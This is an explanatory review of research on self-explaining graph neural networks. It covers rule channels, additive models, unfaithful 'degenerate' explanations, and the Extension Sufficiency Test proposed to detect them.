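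A small network combines the outputs of the two channels and shows how much weight it gives to each. The group found that this network could make the rule channel less readable by applying a hidden rule to the channel's exact confidence, say 0.63. They therefore pushed both channels' outputs gradually towards 0 or 1 during training. On a task where the correct rule was "at least two red nodes", this moved the recovered threshold from an average of 0.17, with wide variation between runs, to a fairly stable 1.23. Since nodes are counted in whole numbers, a threshold of 1.23 means two or more.

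The group tested the design on three synthetic tasks and five real datasets, with ten runs for each. They added the rule channel to GISST, GSAT and a new model, SMGNN, which combines GSAT's extractor with GISST's size penalty. GISST doesn't appear in the synthetic results because it couldn't extract meaningful explanations for two of the tasks.

| Task | What determines the label | SE-GNN alone | Dual-Channel | SE-GNN channel removed | Rule channel removed |
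|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes | at least as many red nodes as blue | 99 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 | 50 / 50 |
| TopoFeature | a cycle and at least two red nodes | 99 / 95 | 100 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 60 / 50 |
| GOODMotif | which of three motifs is present | 93 / 93 | 93 / 93 | 34 / 34 | 93 / 93 |

*Test accuracy in per cent for GSAT / SMGNN, from the first version of the paper.*

The SE-GNNs were already accurate, so the last two columns are more informative. Accuracy hardly changed when the group switched off the channel a task didn't need, but fell to roughly the level of guessing when they switched off one it did need. The models had learned a sensible division of work between the channels, although the group designed RedBlueNodes and TopoFeature to suit one.

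The gains on real data were small. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) rose from 97 to 99 for all three models on AIDS, a set of compounds labelled by activity against HIV. Accuracy on Graph-SST2, the sentence dataset, rose by one or two points. Scores on MUTAG and the image dataset MNIST75sp changed by at most one point, and scores on BBBP fell by one. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs.

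The rules showed more than the accuracy figures did. The group gave every atom in AIDS an extra feature with the value 1, so that the linear model could count atoms, and penalised complexity heavily. The Dual-Channel models still scored 99, while the SE-GNNs alone scored 68 to 70. Their rule was a size threshold of about 13 or 14 atoms, averaged over the eight or nine runs that mainly used the rule channel. A model can therefore do almost perfectly on this benchmark without using any chemistry. A highlighted fragment would probably not have shown this.

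On unfamiliar data, the results depended on whether the task needed the rule. When TopoFeature graphs grew from at most 80 nodes in training to 250, SMGNN scored 55% alone and 93% with the rule channel. On GOODMotif, where the rule channel is irrelevant, adding it raised SMGNN's accuracy from 65% to 82% on one unfamiliar set and lowered it from 62% to 43% on another. Azzolin and colleagues attribute this to the general instability of models not trained for unfamiliar data.

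The extra channel also doesn't reliably make the SE-GNN's own explanations more faithful. The group compared each model's faithfulness before and after randomly shuffling the relevance scores. A ratio near 0 means the real explanations are much better than the shuffled ones, and 1 means they are no better. On TopoFeature, the rule channel improved SMGNN's ratio from 0.65 to 0.04, but GSAT's only from 0.42 to 0.39. On GOODMotif, SMGNN's ratio was 1.00 with or without the rule channel. The group had omitted explanation readout on that dataset, which may be part of the reason.

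The linear channel also can't help with "no node is isolated", the example that motivated much of the theory. It adds up node features and ignores edges, so unless the features already encode each node's connections, the SE-GNN has to learn the task, and its loss still rewards an explanation with a single edge. Azzolin and colleagues suggest more capable rule models as future work.

### Making the whole predictor readable

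Graph additive models give every node a contribution to the score instead of selecting a subgraph. The prediction is the sum of those contributions. *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues, including Passerini and Longa, 2026) presents a version called AMIGA.

AMIGA first searches the training graphs for motifs that occur more often than expected by chance. It then splits each atom's contribution into three parts: the atom's features, the motifs it belongs to, and the combination of the two. For one molecule from a mutagenicity dataset, these parts summed to −0.70, 0.12 and −2.25 over all atoms. Adding the model's constant of 0.67 gives −2.16, which is exactly the model's score for the molecule and corresponds to a probability of about 10% for the positive class. Three bromine atoms accounted for most of the combination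 term, because the model had learned to lower the score when a particular motif contains bromine.

AMIGA has no extractor, so nothing outside the reported contributions can affect the score, but it loses some accuracy. On Mutagenicity, its AUROC (a measure of how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.83, against 0.87 for the best ordinary GNN. On NCI1, another molecular dataset, it was 0.77 against 0.87. AMIGA beat GNAN, an earlier additive model, on eight of ten datasets. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues didn't compare it with GSAT or the Dual-Channel GNN, so it is unclear which approach loses less accuracy.

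An exact sum also does not show whether a part of the molecule is necessary for the prediction. Deleting a bond can break up motifs and so change the contributions of several atoms at once, and Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues caution that the contributions do not estimate the effect of removing a motif. Once the training data fix the zero point, the totals for features, motifs and combinations are unique, but the combination total can be divided among pairs of features and motifs in more than one way. Two versions of the model could therefore make identical predictions and attribute them to different pairs.

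## Explanations unrelated to the prediction and a test that finds them

A minimal explanation may leave out much of what a prediction depends on, but it gets the same label as the whole graph. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain*, Azzolin and colleagues found that an SE-GNN can reach perfect accuracy and the lowest possible loss while giving explanations unrelated to how it inferred the label. They call these explanations degenerate.

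### How an explanation can contain only the answer

Their example is a synthetic dataset called RBGV. Each graph has up to 100 red and blue nodes, connected at random, and its label is positive if the blue nodes outnumber the red ones. Every graph also has exactly one green node and one violet node, which have no edges. Because these two nodes appear in every graph, they give no information about the label.

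An extractor can compare the numbers of red and blue nodes and then select

- the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue;
- the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red.

The classifier outputs "negative" for green and "positive" for violet. Every prediction is correct, but the user sees a single green or violet node and learns nothing about the red and blue ones. The extractor has done all the classification, and the explanation only encodes its answer. Insulating the classifier doesn't help, because it already uses only the explanation.

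Correcting this would not lower the training loss, because the classification error is already zero and the explanation has only one node. With GSAT's constant r at 0.7 and a penalty weight of 1, that node adds 0.36 to the loss and the others add nothing. No explanation can have a lower penalty, since each must contain at least one node. Swapping green and violet in both modules gives an equally good model, so two models with no classification errors could give the same node as the explanation for opposite labels.

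This doesn't contradict the group's earlier theorem about minimal explanations, which assumed that the classifier labels every fragment correctly. That assumption fails here because the classifier labels a violet node on its own as positive, even though it has no blue majority.

Theorem 1 generalises the example to GSAT, the group's own SMGNN and three other designs. It assumes that

- the graph fully determines the label;
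- every graph contains the same set of uninformative nodes, one for each label;
- the explanation is never empty;
- the extractor gives each node either full relevance or the model's baseline score for irrelevant nodes.

The extractor must also be able to work out the label, which not every design allows. The green node has no edges and receives no messages, so ordinary message passing can't make its score depend on the red and blue nodes. The group's experiments used layers that also give each node a sum over the whole graph. GISST scores an edge only from the features of its two endpoints, so it couldn't signal the label in this way.

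The theorem shows that degenerate explanations are possible, not that training will produce them. Using one red node to explain a negative label and one blue node to explain a positive label would give just as low a loss, so which solution the model learns depends on how training happens to go.

An extended version of the theorem drops the requirement that the same nodes appear in every graph. The model can assign any small fragments to labels, as long as each graph contains a fragment assigned to its own label. If those fragments are no larger than the true explanation, the loss is at least as low. Suppose every molecule in a dataset contains carbon and hydrogen. A model could show one carbon atom for "soluble" and one hydrogen atom for "insoluble". In GSAT or SMGNN, this would give a lower loss than highlighting a two-atom hydroxy group, so training would favour the unrelated explanation.

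Azzolin and colleagues also showed that a dishonest developer can make a model give such explanations to hide its use of a protected attribute, usually with little loss of accuracy.

### Why older scores miss the green node

Suppose a graph has three red nodes, two blue, one green and one violet. The model correctly predicts "negative" and shows the green node. The older sufficiency scores each permit one kind of change to the rest of the graph, and each can miss the problem:

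- RFid− deletes edges. The numbers of red and blue nodes stay the same, and so does the prediction.
- Fid− deletes everything except the green node. Zero red nodes are still at least as many as zero blue ones, so the extractor selects green again.
- The group's own sufficiency score swaps in the complement of another graph. In the 2026 experiments that graph always had the same label, so it also had at least as many red nodes as blue.

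Necessity scores don't detect the problem either. Deleting the green node to compute Fid+ removes the signal, so the classifier outputs 0.5 and the node counts as necessary. The same would happen with any node that the extractor used as a signal. Fid− and Fid+ together would therefore rate the green node as both sufficient and necessary.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

The group's new metric, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), permits any combination of node and edge deletions outside the explanation. For an explanation R of a graph G,

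EST(R, G) = the largest change from f(G) to f(G′), over all graphs G′ that contain R and lie within G.

In the example, one such G′ contains the green node, the violet node, one blue node and no red nodes. Blue outnumbers red, so the extractor selects violet and the label flips. The prediction must therefore have depended on something other than the green node. If G′ also left out the violet node, the classifier would output 0.5, and the group also counts such an uncertain output as a rejection.

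Checking every G′ is usually impossible, so EST draws some at random. It always keeps the explanation, keeps each other node with probability one half, and then keeps each remaining edge with probability one half. The group drew 50 altered graphs per input and rejected the explanation if any of them changed the prediction.

The six other nodes in the example can be kept or dropped in 64 ways, and 12 of these lead to a rejection. Fifty draws will almost certainly include one of the 12. An average would be much more lenient, because the prediction stays the same in the other 52 cases, or 81%. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026), by another group, also proposes sampling subgraphs that contain the explanation and checking whether each keeps the label. If an evaluator averaged those checks, the green node would score 0.81 on this graph.

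To compare EST with older metrics, Azzolin and colleagues used GSAT, SMGNN and DIR models that they knew gave unrelated explanations. DIR always returns a fixed share of the nodes, and Theorem 1 doesn't cover it. Besides RBGV, the data were

- MNISTsp, handwritten digits converted to graphs of small image patches;
- MUTAG, here a set of 4,337 molecules and not the smaller set of 188;
- SST2P, sentences converted to graphs, each with one comma and one full stop added as unconnected nodes.

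| Dataset | Fid− | RFid− | Complement swap | Fid+ | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12–32 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 15–27 | 48–49 |
| MNISTsp | 65–93 | 99 | 99 | 38–58 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21–70 | 70–75 | 99 | 4–5 | 94–97 |
| SST2P | 8–51 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 9–44 | 49–62 |

*Percentage of unrelated explanations that each metric rejected, as a range over the three models. Higher is better.*

EST was the only metric that did well on all four datasets. Complement swapping did slightly better on MUTAG, but it also rejects good explanations. In a second check on RBGV and MNISTsp, it rejected 35% to 93% of explanations that contained everything relevant to the label, while EST rejected 1% to 7%.

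EST still missed about half of the unrelated explanations on RBGV, probably in large part because of how it samples. If a graph has 80 red nodes and 20 blue, keeping each with probability one half leaves about 40 red and 10 blue, so the label almost never flips. An altered graph with one blue node and no red ones would reveal the problem, but random draws are very unlikely to produce it. With more draws, EST's rejection rate for GSAT on RBGV rose to about 65%, while the older metrics levelled off at about 17% or didn't improve.

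### What a rejection means

A rejection by EST means that changing something outside the explanation changed the prediction, but the explanation may still be related to the label. With an exhaustive search, EST accepts every prime implicant explanation and rejects every minimal explanation that isn't also a prime implicant. It would therefore reject a single red node as an explanation of a red majority, even though red nodes are relevant to that label.

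Some rejections may also be false alarms. A molecule with half its atoms missing doesn't resemble anything in the training data, and the network may change its prediction for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues tolerate this risk because they would rather reject some faithful explanations than accept unfaithful ones. False alarm rates were low on RBGV and MNISTsp, at 1% to 7%, but the group didn't run that check on molecules, where deleting random atoms seems especially likely to produce unnatural graphs.

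Passing the test is weak evidence too. EST measures only sufficiency, so it can't detect irrelevant extras, and an explanation that covers the whole graph always passes. A degenerate explanation can also pass on some inputs. If a graph has three red nodes and no blue ones, no deletion can produce a blue majority, so the green node passes as an explanation. It is also a prime implicant explanation by the group's definitions. The group left open whether such explanations can be degenerate, and this one appears to be. Judging a model by its rejection rate over many graphs is therefore safer than judging it by one accepted explanation.

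### What ordinary training produced

The group then trained the same three designs in the usual way, with settings tuned to favour small explanations without losing much accuracy. For SMGNN on MNISTsp, they raised both penalties on the relevance scores a hundredfold. For DIR on RBGV, they cut the share of nodes in the explanation from 50% to 1%. They left GSAT at its standard settings.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid− | Typical explanation |
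|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | one red or one blue node |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | violet node (negative), one blue node (positive) |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | green and violet nodes (negative), nothing (positive) |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | the digit and some background |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | background |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | scattered atoms, such as carbon and nitrogen |
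| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | scattered atoms, such as carbon and hydrogen |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | the whole graph |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | punctuation and common function words |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | emotional words |

*Figures in per cent. The last column mostly describes examples from a single training run. DIR is missing for MNISTsp and MUTAG because its accuracy there was poor.*

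The clearest contrast is on MNISTsp, where GSAT highlighted the digit and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. SMGNN classified 86.8% of the images correctly while highlighting background, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. SMGNN's relevance scores ranked the digit's patches slightly worse than chance (43 out of 100, compared with 82.5 for GSAT).

SMGNN may have leaked information in the way that hard scores are meant to stop, rather than signalling the label as in the red-blue example. Its scores on MNISTsp and MUTAG sometimes collapsed towards zero or never reached the threshold of 0.5, so the group rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 within each graph before selecting the explanation. A classifier that weights messages by these low scores could still receive weak information from the digit, and the explanation would be just as misleading.

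The results for RBGV are closer to the theorem. In one SMGNN run, the explanations for negative graphs consisted of green and violet nodes. EST rejected 99% of them and Fid− rejected none. In one GSAT run, the explanations had about one red node for a negative label and one blue node for a positive label. EST rejected 59% of these minimal explanations because the model had to compare all the red and blue nodes to get the label right. A user couldn't tell from the rejection rates alone which model had selected irrelevant nodes, and would have to look at the explanations as well.

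GSAT's 0% on SST2P is also poor evidence of quality, because GSAT gave nearly every word a score close to 1 and returned the whole sentence, leaving EST nothing to delete. SMGNN's 4.3% on the same data is more encouraging, because its explanations were selective and highlighted words a reader would use to judge the sentiment.

Azzolin and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell by eye whether an explanation for the molecules is faithful. Carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen on their own are weak evidence of mutagenicity. All the metrics in the comparison rejected a substantial share of the explanations, but some of those rejections could be wrong.

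### Redundancy and self-consistency

Work by Wenxin Tai's group at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China deals mostly with the opposite problem, explanations that include too much. Weak size penalties leave redundant edges in explanations. To reduce them, Tai and colleagues proposed in 2025 combining the explanations of several independently trained models. Using five models takes about 400% more computation.

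Azzolin and colleagues describe the Trento results as complementary to the finding about redundancy, since weak penalties can produce redundant explanations and strong penalties can produce unrelated ones. In their May 2026 paper on self-inconsistency, Tai and colleagues likewise attribute degenerate explanations to overly strong penalties on size. Their explanation fits the SMGNN experiments, but the theorem holds for any penalty weight and even covers CAL, a design whose loss has no penalty on size.

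The self-consistency penalty wouldn't solve the Trento problem. It rewards the extractor for selecting an explanation again when given only that explanation. Tai and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if f(R) = f(G). The green node passes both tests, because an extractor given only that node selects it again. The violet node also passes if the extractor returns any node it receives alone. A model could therefore be perfectly self-consistent and still give only degenerate explanations.

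In the May 2026 paper, Tai and colleagues suggest that the model gives stable high scores to edges it needs for the prediction, while the scores of many other edges may change on a second pass, when the model processes its own explanation. Their method, Self-Denoising, lowers each score in proportion to how much it changed. It brought explanations closer to the known answers in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 3.9 points, and added 4% to 6% more computation. It would not lower the green node's score, because that score doesn't change.

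Tai and colleagues expect important edges to keep high scores because the classifier can't predict correctly without them, and they expect accuracy to fall once the penalty is too strong for those scores to stay high. Their experiment with SMGNN on synthetic motifs fits this, as accuracy fell from 95–97% to 81% under the strongest penalty. In the red-blue example, however, accuracy stays perfect although no red or blue node has a high score, because the extractor conveys the answer in another way. Accuracy therefore can't be relied on to fall when the explanation leaves out what matters. On MNISTsp, SMGNN's accuracy was only about three points lower with the stronger penalties (86.8% against 89.9%).

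Tai and colleagues also report that SMGNN and GSAT score 98 and 99 out of 100 for ranking the known important edges in Mutagenicity, whereas EST rejected most of the Trento models' explanations on similar molecules. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the Trento models scored atoms instead of bonds, SMGNN had much stronger penalties, and a good ranking doesn't show that the prediction depends only on the top-ranked edges. The May 2026 paper cites the Trento result without disputing it, but its experiments don't test for degenerate explanations because they measure faithfulness with Fid−, which the green node passes.

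### Similar failures in other kinds of model

Azzolin and colleagues draw a parallel with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can read, such as "has wings", and then infer the label from those concepts. Such a model can get the label right while using a concept to mean something other than its name suggests. Neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, have the same weakness. A degenerate explanation differs in that the evidence the model presents doesn't match its own behaviour, whatever a person would have expected. The only fully reliable remedy known for misused concepts is to have people label them in detail, which isn't possible for SE-GNNs because they have no predefined concepts.

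Text models that select a few words and classify from them are a closer match. Researchers noticed in 2019 that these models could encode the label in trivial patterns such as punctuation. One proposed remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from the words left out, and to penalise the word selector if that classifier succeeds. DIR uses a similar mechanism, but it still highlighted punctuation on SST2P and the violet node on RBGV.

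The same failure can occur when a GNN labels individual nodes, for instance by whether each has more red or blue neighbours. In slides for a May 2026 seminar, Azzolin and colleagues wrote that their insights also apply to graph transformers and graph foundation models. However, the experiments in the 2026 paper cover only GNNs that classify whole graphs.
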